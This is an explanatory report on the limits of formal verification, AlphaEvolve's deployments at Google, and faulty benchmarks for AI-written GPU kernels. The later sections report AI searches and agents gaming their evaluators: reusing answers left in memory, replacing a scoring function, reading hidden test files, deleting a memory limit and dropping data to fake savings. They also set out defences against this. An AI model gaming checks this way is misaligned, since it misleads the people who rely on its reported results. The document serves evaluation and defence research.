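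Others have begun to work on more common chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library it uses. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code of libsignal, which implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. One proved property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

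Users who no longer have to trust the compiler still have to trust a formal description of the chip. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine-code description that no proof covers. At 50 lines a page, a reviewer would have to read about 520 pages instead of 130,000, which is feasible, but one wrong line could still be hard to find.

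An accurate description of a machine can still leave something out. Anthropic's description covers programs that run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. A program that uses two threads may fail because both change the same data at once, which can't happen in the model. Similarly, if a description of a chip covers the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, a proof based on it can't rule out that an attacker could learn a secret key by timing the program.

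Some proofs assume even more. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Besides the usual assumptions, such as the soundness of Lean's kernel, these proofs assume that memory behaves consistently and that the mechanism connecting separately verified components is correct. SP1's developers disclosed these assumptions in their announcement, but someone who read only the words "formally verified" would not know about them.

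### The code around the verified part

The best evidence about where verified software fails comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which found 16 bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when some crash or messages arrive late.

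| Location | Bugs | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed on an incomplete request |

The Verdi crash occurred when the server tried to decode a fragment of a request. The server treated each read as a whole request, but TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, may deliver a message in pieces. In another Verdi bug, a client could put a line break and a second command inside an item's name, causing later requests to return the wrong values.

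Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which one client stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. A duplicate of the first message then arrives and restores "NA", so a third client sees the reply but not the request that caused it. Chapar's proof ruled this out only for a network that does not duplicate messages. Ariane 5's software also relied on an assumption that held only for Ariane 4.

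None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the researchers looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so verification worked on the parts it covered. The faults were in interface components that typically contain only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that focuses on these components and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the share of bugs in each layer may differ in commercial software.

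In many commercial systems, the proof or formal specification covers only the design, and programmers write the code separately. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, attributes bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, to the difficulty of turning a formal specification into production code. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca's results also support it.

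### The attack on WPA2

In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. WPA2 uses a four-way handshake, an exchange of four messages in which a phone and a Wi-Fi access point agree on a new key. More than a decade earlier, other researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity.

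When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key, starts a packet counter and sends the fourth message as confirmation. If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point sends the third again, and many devices responded by reinstalling the same key and resetting the counter. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the fourth message, though the attack does not reveal the key.

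WPA2 uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, then combines the stream with the packet by exclusive or. This operation gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. Resetting the counter makes the stream repeat. Suppose the stream is 0110 and two packets contain 1010 and 0011. The encrypted packets are 1100 and 0101. Combining them cancels the stream and gives 1001, the same result as combining the original packets. An attacker who can guess that the first packet was 1010, perhaps because it contains a standard greeting, can combine it with 1001 to get the second packet, 0011.

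Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the attack does not contradict the proofs. The key remained secret, as proved, but the formal model did not cover when a device should install it. Users had taken a theorem about the key's secrecy as a guarantee that their traffic was secret. Proving the same theorem about machine code would not have prevented the attack, because the specification also needed to forbid a device from using the same key and counter for two different packets.

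### Testing the specification

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He reasoned that a language model's mistakes don't matter when a proof checker can catch them. This holds for mistakes in a proof, but a proof checker can't detect that a specification fails to describe what the program should do.

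*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software package in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show that the code is correct, because the model wrote both the formal description of the code and the properties to prove. If the model misunderstood the code, both could contain the same mistake.

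One remedy is to check that the properties people expect can be proved from the specification. Fonseca and colleagues recommend doing this, and also using the specification to verify applications built on top of the system. IronFleet's specification would have allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice. An engineer who tried to prove from that specification alone that a counter increases by exactly one per request would have failed and discovered the gap. The same method works for the sorting specification that accepts an empty list as output, since an attempt to prove that the output is as long as the input would fail. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right property to try.

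A person can also approve the specification before the proving starts. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues used one agent to write specifications under human guidance and other agents to prove them, and the provers could not change what people had approved. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a library for AI-written quantum algorithms, similarly separates the review of a statement from the checking of its proof. This prevents an agent from weakening a theorem to make it easier to prove, but the reviewer still has to notice omissions. Checking a translation back into English can help, although the version of this check Amster and colleagues tested was wrong about one time in ten.

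People can also write a program that generates specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translations from Rocq into Lean. A person defines once what makes any translation correct, and the generator produces the specific requirement for each item. Theorem reports that this made verification 350 times faster than doing it by hand. The library project similarly produced each theorem by combining a fuzz test with a general rule against crashing. Reviewers have much less to read with this approach, but a mistake in the general rule affects every theorem made from it.

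Where nobody has written a specification, AI can propose one from the code. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers general properties code should have, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and looks for inputs that violate them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most popular Python packages. A violation can mean that the code is wrong or that the agent guessed a property the code was never meant to have, so the researchers validated the reports extensively by hand. If a proposed property is too weak to expose a bug, no violation appears and nobody is alerted.

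Some developers have responded by describing their guarantees more carefully. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) explains that Cryspen, which makes verified open-source libraries, is revising its documentation to show what it has verified, against which specifications and under which assumptions. This helps because the person choosing a library usually knows things its makers could not, such as whether it will run on several threads or receive files larger than 64 MB.

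## AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres, chips and training code

Google uses AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems as well as on mathematics. Novikov and colleagues describe four artifacts from this work: a formula for assigning jobs to machines, a rule for splitting up matrix multiplications, a change to a chip's circuitry, and a faster version of a program that language models run constantly. Each has to save time or resources without causing wrong results. Engineers can sometimes guarantee correct results in advance, but they have to measure the savings, which depend on the machines and their workload.

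### The scheduling formula

Borg, the system that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processors (CPUs) and memory. If a machine runs out of one resource, engineers call what is left of the other a stranded resource, because no new job can use it. For example, 24 GB of free memory is stranded on a machine with no free CPUs.

The task is bin packing with two quantities instead of one. Borg needs a function that gives every suitable machine a score, and it sends the job to the machine with the highest score, among other objectives. AlphaEvolve started from the function Google was already using and found this one:

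score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula penalises placements that would take a larger share of one resource than of the other. The table shows the scores of three machines for a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory.

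| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 CPUs, 32 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 | 0 CPUs, 24 GB |
| B | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| C | 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 CPUs, 24 GB |

Machine A gets the lowest score because the job would strand 24 GB of its memory. Machines B and C are equally balanced, but C ranks higher because the job takes a smaller share of it. Best fit, the rule FunSearch started from, would do the opposite and fill the fuller machine.

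Borg determines which machines are available and able to run a job before the formula ranks them. A bad formula can therefore waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine without room for it. Novikov and colleagues call the decisions "effectively correct by construction", meaning the surrounding code guarantees a valid assignment whatever the ranking. FunSearch's skeleton guaranteed valid bin packings in the same way. The guarantee for Borg assumes the formula always returns a number. As printed, the formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory, so other code has to exclude such requests.

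The evaluator scored each candidate formula in a simulator, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across Google's fleet. The researchers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the existing function, and Google introduced it throughout the fleet. Measurements after the roll-out agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the formula had been in production for more than a year.

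Measurements from the real fleet are the best evidence for a claim about efficiency, because they reflect anything the simulator's designers left out. But an average over the whole fleet doesn't show whether some kinds of job now wait longer or some data centres have lost capacity.

The researchers chose AlphaEvolve over a neural network trained by trial and error to do the same ranking, partly because AlphaEvolve's formula performed better and partly because engineers can read the formula, predict its behaviour and debug it.

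### Splitting up a matrix multiplication

The second artifact is part of a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model. A kernel here is a short program that performs one operation on a specialised chip, and it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. This one multiplies matrices by dividing a large multiplication into smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the hardware.

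AlphaEvolve wrote a heuristic that chooses the tile sizes. It could not change the multiplication itself, so a poor choice makes the kernel slower but does not change the mathematics. The computed results can still vary slightly, because tile sizes can change the order of additions, which affects rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. Real chips keep more digits, and the differences are usually too small to matter in training.

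The evaluator could time the kernel on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, so no simulator was necessary. The researchers automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, then used half for the search and kept the other half for testing. On average, the kernel ran 23 percent faster with the new heuristic than with the one experts had written, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so the two figures are consistent if this kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, whereas engineers had previously spent several months on such work.

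Both halves of the data came from the same users, so the test supports using the heuristic for the shapes those users work with, but a future model with very different matrices might get poor tiles. This would only slow training, and engineers could detect the slowdown by timing the kernel and fix it by running the search again.

### A circuit and an attention kernel

For the third artifact, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. It worked in Verilog, the standard language for describing hardware, and removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two four-bit numbers is at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits into five bits. If a circuit reserves six bits for the sum, the sixth is always 0, and removing it saves space and power without changing any result.

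A wrong edit could have made the chip calculate incorrectly, and nobody can patch a circuit after the chip is made. But the new circuit had to give the same output as the original for every input, so the original served as a complete specification. Google required the proposal to pass "robust verification methods", and the TPU's designers confirmed that it was correct before Google integrated it into an upcoming chip.

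Synthesis tools, which translate Verilog into logic gates, independently made the same simplification later in the design process. This is further evidence that the change was correct. It also suggests that the finished chip would have been just as small without AlphaEvolve, which only made the improvement earlier and in code that engineers read.

The fourth artifact speeds up attention, the calculation by which a language model weighs the parts of a text against one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated and already optimised for graphics processors. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's outputs with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel became 32 percent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15 percent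 faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report that this code was deployed.

The experts' confirmation was important because random inputs can miss rare failures. Attention involves exponentials, and e⁸⁹ is too large for the standard 32-bit number format. Kernels normally avoid this overflow by subtracting the largest value first. A search for speed would favour a kernel that skipped the subtraction, because it would save a little time and still match the original on random inputs of moderate size, but it would fail on larger ones.

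### Limiting what the search can break

| Artifact | What the search could change | What the search measured | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling formula | The ranking of suitable machines | Simulated performance on past workloads | Unseen recent workloads, then the real fleet |
| Tiling heuristic | Tile sizes | Running time on real TPUs | Matrix shapes outside the search |
| TPU circuit | One arithmetic circuit | Area and power | Verification and review by the designers |
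| Attention kernel | Compiler-generated code | Running time, with tests on random inputs | Human confirmation for all inputs |

In all four cases, people confined the search to a small part of the system whose failures they could bound. A bad ranking or tile size could at worst reduce efficiency. The circuit and the attention kernel could have produced wrong answers, but each had an existing version that defined the right answer for every input, and experts compared the new version with it.

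*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that performance problems in computer systems suit AI search for similar reasons. For instance, it is simple to check whether a load balancer has assigned every task. The code being revised is often short enough to read, and simulators make it easy to test many candidates. A longer follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve on ten such problems.

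Some of their experiments show that a search with more freedom can produce programs that violate the task's requirements. One program was supposed to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. When the language model could rewrite the whole file, it produced a version that left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90 percent. In another task, a rewritten program deleted the variable that held the graphics processors' memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued as if there were no limit.

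Cheng and colleagues found that such exploits were less frequent and less subtle when the model could edit only marked passages, since the memory limit can then be kept outside the editable part. Restricting edits is not enough if the score has a gap. One search had to spread the work of a language model's experts, which are its specialised components, evenly over several processors. It achieved an excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight, and the researchers had to change the evaluator so that every expert received at least one copy.

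Correctness by construction is even harder when the search designs an entire system. Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, gave AI agents a $50 budget to build a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. Their store was fast but lost updates. This can happen when two users each read a count of 10, add 1 and write 11, when the count should be 12. Another generated system performed very well, but manual inspection found a data race, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations.

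Tests can't cover every order in which concurrent operations might run, so Zheng and colleagues want agents to prove that their systems meet a formal specification. They doubt that stronger models will remove the need for this, since a more capable agent may find subtler gaps in a vague request. Google avoided much of the difficulty by having AlphaEvolve revise only Borg's ranking function.

### Simulators and unfamiliar workloads

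Restricting the search does not ensure that a heuristic will be efficient outside the simulator. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) lists 14 systems in which language models help decide how AI workloads share machines. AlphaEvolve is the only one with a reported production deployment. Most of the other evidence comes from simulation, and Shen and colleagues warn that the resulting policies can overfit the evaluator. The 0.7 percent figure is therefore much better supported than is usual in this field.

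The simulator Cheng and colleagues used for scheduling database transactions assumes that every operation takes one unit of time. In a real database, reading from disk takes far longer than reading from memory, so the best schedule in the simulator may not be the best in practice. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes a similar example of oversimplification from the company Pebble. An Nvidia tool that predicts how quickly processors will run a language model applied the same correction factor, 0.8, to every workload, which led it to recommend settings that were not the best. AlphaEvolve found formulas that reduced the prediction error by 56 percent. A search can thus improve an evaluator as well as exploit its errors, but someone needs real measurements to tell which it has done.

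Cheng and colleagues recommend testing candidates in stages, first on a model that takes little compute, then on more detailed simulators and finally on the real system. They also show how easily a search can overfit. One of their examples uses spot instances, computing capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount of 60 to 90 percent but can withdraw at any moment. The program has to decide when to use spot instances and when to pay full price, so that a job finishes by its deadline. When the evaluator used only one pattern of spot availability, the resulting program did worse on patterns not used in the evaluation. Evaluating on more varied patterns reduced the overfitting.

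More detailed feedback did not always help either. In the same task, the search reduced costs by 7.7 percent when the feedback showed only the overall cost, by 13.0 percent when it showed the five worst cases, and by 10.2 percent when it broke down every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. For their main result on this problem, the search used 30 percent of the recorded patterns, and the researchers then reported performance on the full set. If the full set included that 30 percent, the final score was only partly a held-out test. Google's test of the scheduling formula used only unseen data.

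Even a good held-out test is a weak check of performance during rare events. If a formula does 10 percent worse in one snapshot out of a thousand, its average score changes by only 0.01 percent. A power failure that sends every job from one data centre to others at once might not appear in the snapshots. Borg would still choose only machines able to run each job, but neither the search nor the test would have measured how efficiently the formula places jobs in that situation.

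Workloads also change after deployment, as *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) shows with a one-year record of requests to language models in production. In experiments with changing workloads from a Swiss computing centre, *Autopoiesis* (2026) compares ways of deciding when to update the plan for assigning requests to processors. A method that kept using an old plan had 50 percent higher latency than a policy found by AI search, which replanned nine times when the workload was volatile and twice when it was stable.

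Novikov and colleagues describe the scheduling formula as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. If Google buys machines with a different ratio of CPUs to memory, or if AI jobs displace other work, the gain could shrink. To measure any loss, engineers would need to keep the old function running on part of the fleet or compare the two again in an up-to-date simulator. Zheng and colleagues mention the more ambitious option of generating a new system whenever the workload shifts and moving the data across while it is in use. Each new system would need the full set of checks.

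### Deployments in 2026

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to an update from Novikov and colleagues. It also took two days to find better cache replacement policies, which decide what to discard when fast memory is full. This had previously taken people months. For Spanner, one of Google's databases, it improved the rules for merging stored files, which cut write amplification (the number of bytes written to storage for each byte a user saves) by 20 percent. Its results also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9 percent.

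The update quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. The change reported in 2025 simply removed unnecessary bits, so Dean may have been describing a later design.

The update reports these gains without describing the tests behind them. A faulty compiler optimisation can be more serious than a bad cache policy, which only slows programs down because the discarded data still exists in slower memory. The compiler fault can change what a program does, and it may affect every program the compiler handles. Engineers therefore need evidence that the optimised programs behave as before, as well as a good average score on size or speed.

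Google made AlphaEvolve available to selected customers in December 2025 and to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers write their own evaluators. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) call the evaluator a "ground truth", which overstates the reliability of a simulator or a set of tests. InfoQ (2026) warns that the search may produce fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss.

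Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe the process in four steps: define the problem, write a scoring function, run the search and deploy the result directly in production. The list has no separate held-out test or review before deployment, both of which Google used for its own artifacts. Some customers add their own safeguards. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts. Its staff had to foresee that predicting too little demand could leave it without stock, and add a strict penalty for this to the score.

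### The effect of cheaper training

Google's evaluators measured how much computing the artifacts saved but not how Google would use the savings. If training takes 1 percent less time, the same computing budget allows about 1 percent more training. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1 percent, but improvements to chips, kernels and scheduling add up. Cheng and colleagues expect a "virtuous cycle" in which AI methods improve AI systems and so speed up further discoveries. The tiling heuristic, which AlphaEvolve found using Gemini, is an early example because it shortened Gemini's own training.

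Whether faster AI development is desirable depends on what the resulting models can do, who uses them and how well their developers can control them. The tiling heuristic speeds up the training of harmful and useful models equally, and no test of the kernel could show which kind it is being used to train. Each improvement looks too small to matter on its own, so an assessment of the wider effect would have to consider the combined savings and how Google plans to use them.

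## GPU kernels: speed records that came from faults in the test

Human experts confirmed that AlphaEvolve's attention kernel was correct for all inputs before Google used it as evidence of progress. The Japanese company Sakana AI relied more on automatic tests when it announced a similar system in February 2025. Within days, an outsider found that some of the company's record-breaking GPU kernels had passed the tests without performing the required computation.

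### What Sakana's system searched for

Many researchers build neural networks with PyTorch, a library that supplies a ready-made kernel for each common operation. An expert can sometimes write a faster one in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. For example, a kernel that combines two operations may need to fetch the data from memory only once. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this work.

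The system attempted the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark of 100 single operations, 100 short combinations of operations and 50 larger network designs. For each task, a language model translated the PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel. The system then searched for faster versions over ten rounds of four proposals each. The prompts included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, arranged from slowest to fastest.

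Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* checks a kernel by running it on random inputs and comparing the outputs with those of the original PyTorch code. It then times both programs. A speed-up of 2 means the new kernel takes half as long as the original.

Sakana announced that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. The largest speed-ups that Lange and colleagues reported were 381 times for instance normalization, which rescales data inside a network, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a far smaller median speed-up of 1.52 times.

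### How the fault came to light

After Sakana published about 30,000 of the kernels, the Twitter user main_horse ran them and found that the speed-ups did not hold up. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check.

Faults of this kind can arise because computers don't usually erase memory when a program has finished with it. Suppose an evaluator computes the right answer with PyTorch, releases the memory that holds it and then runs the new kernel. If the kernel requests a block of the same size, it may receive the one that still contains the answer and can return it without calculating anything. The outputs then match, and the kernel appears to be extremely fast.

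*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana confirmed the memory exploit, said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised. The company had repaired the evaluator and promised to revise the paper. Halfacree's original article mentions that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, so the company knew about this type of cheating before the announcement but had not found every way to do it.

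A chart in the amended paper shows a best speed-up of about 4 for instance normalization, instead of 381. The median is still 1.52, because a few extreme values have little effect on a median. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results showed a gain closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to a Nikkei Asia headline in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*. That is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.

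### Why a search finds rare faults

Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one incorrect kernel in a million. That would be good enough for checking a single kernel submitted by a person. But if a search tests n incorrect kernels, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Incorrect kernels tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 30,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
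| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

Suppose the search also finds 1,000 correct kernels, the best of which is twice as fast as PyTorch. If one incorrect kernel also passes, a spot check of the 1,001 accepted kernels would probably miss it. But the search reports the fastest kernel, and one that skips the calculation might appear 100 times faster. After a million incorrect candidates, the chance that the reported kernel is incorrect is therefore about 63 percent, even though nearly all the accepted kernels are correct.

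Sakana's search was much smaller than this. With about 30,000 kernels, a one-in-a-million fault would have had only a 3 percent chance of turning up. The actual fault was easier to hit. Lange and colleagues say in the amended paper that it let the system avoid the check in "a small percentage of cases".

The formula also assumes that every incorrect candidate has the same chance of passing. In a search with feedback, this stops being true once an incorrect kernel passes. That kernel goes into later prompts as the fastest example, and the language models propose variations on it, many of which may use the same exploit.

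### The repaired benchmark

The memory exploit relied on a fault in the evaluator's code, but many of KernelBench's tasks were also faulty. Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of Sakana's search on the 200 tasks that involve single operations or short combinations of them (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, September 2025). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered contaminated.

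They list 88 of the 200 tasks as contaminated. In some, all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if the evaluator tolerates errors of 0.01. In others, the output hardly changes when the input does. The most common problem is a PyTorch baseline that does unnecessary work. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified these baselines, so the figure of 1.49 depends partly on its judgment.

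One such task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. Multiplying each row by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same result with only a million multiplications. Sakana's kernel used this shortcut and was 51 times faster than the baseline. The kernel is correct, but a PyTorch user could get much of this speedup by rewriting the original code.

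Another task has a softmax near the end, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1. The remaining steps turn this into the same constant for every input, so the earlier calculations don't affect the output. The winning kernel returned the constant and achieved a 124x speed-up.

Lange and colleagues call both of these kernels "cheating", which is a little unfair, because each gives the right answer for every input. The faults are in the choice of baseline and in a specification that requires a constant output. Sakana's amended paper, which already described the memory exploit, still reported speed-ups of more than 50 times for both tasks.

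The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, uses operations from practical networks, including the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. It tests each kernel with several initial states and input configurations. It also measures running time in more than one way, which matters for small kernels because delays in the main processor can last longer than the kernel takes to run. The benchmark covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a network's parameters, as well as the forward pass, which produces the network's output. KernelBench tested only the forward pass.

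On twelve robust-kbench tasks, the search found forward kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, with smaller gains for the backward pass. The researchers then ran some of the kernels on input sizes the search had not used. A kernel for part of ResNet kept its advantage, but those for two simpler operations lost speed. The search had checked correctness in several settings but measured speed in only one, so a kernel could be correct in general but fast for only one input size.

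### Faulty evaluators in 2026

The problem remained common a year later. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal. Leading models could cheat on 323 tasks (16 percent) when given only the task description. The true number of faulty tasks may be higher, since other models might find exploits that these missed.

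Search systems like AlphaEvolve have similar trouble. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) present a system in which a coding agent plans its own search instead of following a fixed procedure. While adapting evaluators from earlier work, they repeatedly found faults that let programs score well without solving the task.

| Task | What the program did | Its score | Best honest score |
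|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from a signal | Returned two data points instead of a full signal | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Remove noise from a signal | Replaced the function that measures correlation | 200,000,000 | 0.795 |
| Reorder a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work | Returned the same made-up row many times | 0.994 | 0.737 |
| Spread a language model's experts evenly over processors | Used stored answers for workloads it should have had to predict | 0.201 | 0.153 |

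The two-point signal came from AgentDiscover's run with the original evaluator. This result would have put AgentDiscover well ahead of its closest competitor, which scored 0.823. Farahbakhsh and colleagues excluded it, corrected the evaluator and reran all the competing systems on this task.

Their correction enforces the signal's length but keeps the scoring formula, so that scores stay comparable with earlier work. The formula rewards smoothness, and the true signal has some oscillations, so it scores only 0.727. All five systems in the comparison scored higher than that with the corrected evaluator, so a higher score on this task doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate signal.

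Faults like these can spread because research groups reuse one another's tasks. AgentDiscover's tests include CloudCast, the data-copying task in which Cheng and colleagues saw a program leave out some of the data. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) also uses CloudCast in its comparison of ways to organise such searches. An undetected fault in a shared evaluator could distort the rankings in every study that uses it.

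### Defences and what they miss

The most direct defence is to isolate the evaluator from the program it scores. NIST, the US standards institute, considers gaming an especially serious problem with AI agents because they can often write and run code. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore run each submitted program in a separate container, pass only its proposed solution to the evaluator, and compute the score in a process the program cannot access. This stops a program from replacing the correlation function or printing its own score.

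The load-balancing task shows how thorough the separation has to be. The agent could not see the future workloads from its own workspace, but the programs it submitted could read the file containing them. Programs that read it raised a measure of balance from 0.25 to 0.44. Blocking certain keywords did not prevent this, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces. Programs also printed the workloads they received, and the evaluator returned this text to the agent as feedback. Later programs contained answers for those workloads. The corrected evaluator hides both the file and the printed text.

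Isolating the evaluator does not fix a bad scoring rule. Even a perfectly isolated evaluator would have given the two-point signal and the repeated row high scores if it did not check their form. GPU kernels are also harder to isolate than solutions that are only data, because the evaluator has to run a kernel to time it. The evaluator can at least run the kernel before computing the right answer, so that there is no finished answer in memory to reuse.

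Fresh random inputs make stored answers useless. The load-balancing evaluator replayed the same workloads in the same order every time, so printing them helped. Varying the size of the inputs, as robust-kbench did, also exposes kernels that are fast for only one size. But fresh inputs would not have prevented the memory exploit, since PyTorch would have left the right answer to each new input in memory. They also can't expose the constant softmax kernel, which is right for all inputs, and they may miss errors that occur only on rare inputs.

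A second language model can review the code before or after the tests. Lange and colleagues developed three such reviewers, which looked for compilation errors, memory errors and numerical errors. They tuned each one on 30 kernels, half of them faulty. The reviewers' accuracies were 82, 80 and 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Filtering with the reviewers raised the share of valid forward kernels among those sent for testing from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. This is good evidence that reviewers save testing time, but weaker evidence that they can stop exploits, because most of the errors they removed were ordinary compilation failures.

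Even a useful reviewer may not protect a large search from false winners. If it catches 73 percent of the false kernels that would otherwise pass, the chance of a false winner in the example above falls from 63 to about 24 percent after a million incorrect candidates. After ten million, the chance is 93 percent even with the reviewer. The true chance could be higher, because a search that uses the reviewer's verdict also selects for code that misleads the reviewer.

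Plausibility limits reject scores that no valid solution could reach. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a score of 200 million that depends on a correlation is obviously false. The AlphaEvolve scores that exceeded a proved mathematical limit were also obviously false. For kernels, the limit can come from the hardware. If a task requires moving 4 gigabytes of data and the processor can move 2,000 gigabytes per second, a kernel that does the full work needs at least 2 milliseconds.

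These limits are easy to apply but catch only cheating that produces implausible scores. The stored answers in the load-balancing task raised the score from 0.153 to 0.201, which could easily be mistaken for a research advance. A limit can also flag a correct program. The softmax kernel, for example, may finish faster than the full calculation could because that calculation was unnecessary. An implausible score is therefore a reason for someone to examine both the program and the task.

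Zhong and colleagues try to find an evaluator's faults before anyone relies on it. Their hacker–fixer loop alternates between trying to exploit a verifier and repairing it, so that people do not have to patch each task by hand. The repairs depend on which exploits the attacks find, so a later model may find one that the loop missed.

Finally, researchers can recheck the fastest kernels with a slower, exact test. A search may produce thousands of candidates, but only the few that someone wants to use need this test. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) shows that proofs are becoming practical for this purpose. It presents formally verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, written almost entirely by AI agents. A kernel that returned an answer left in memory could not pass such a check, because the proof must show that the kernel's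 own instructions produce the answer.

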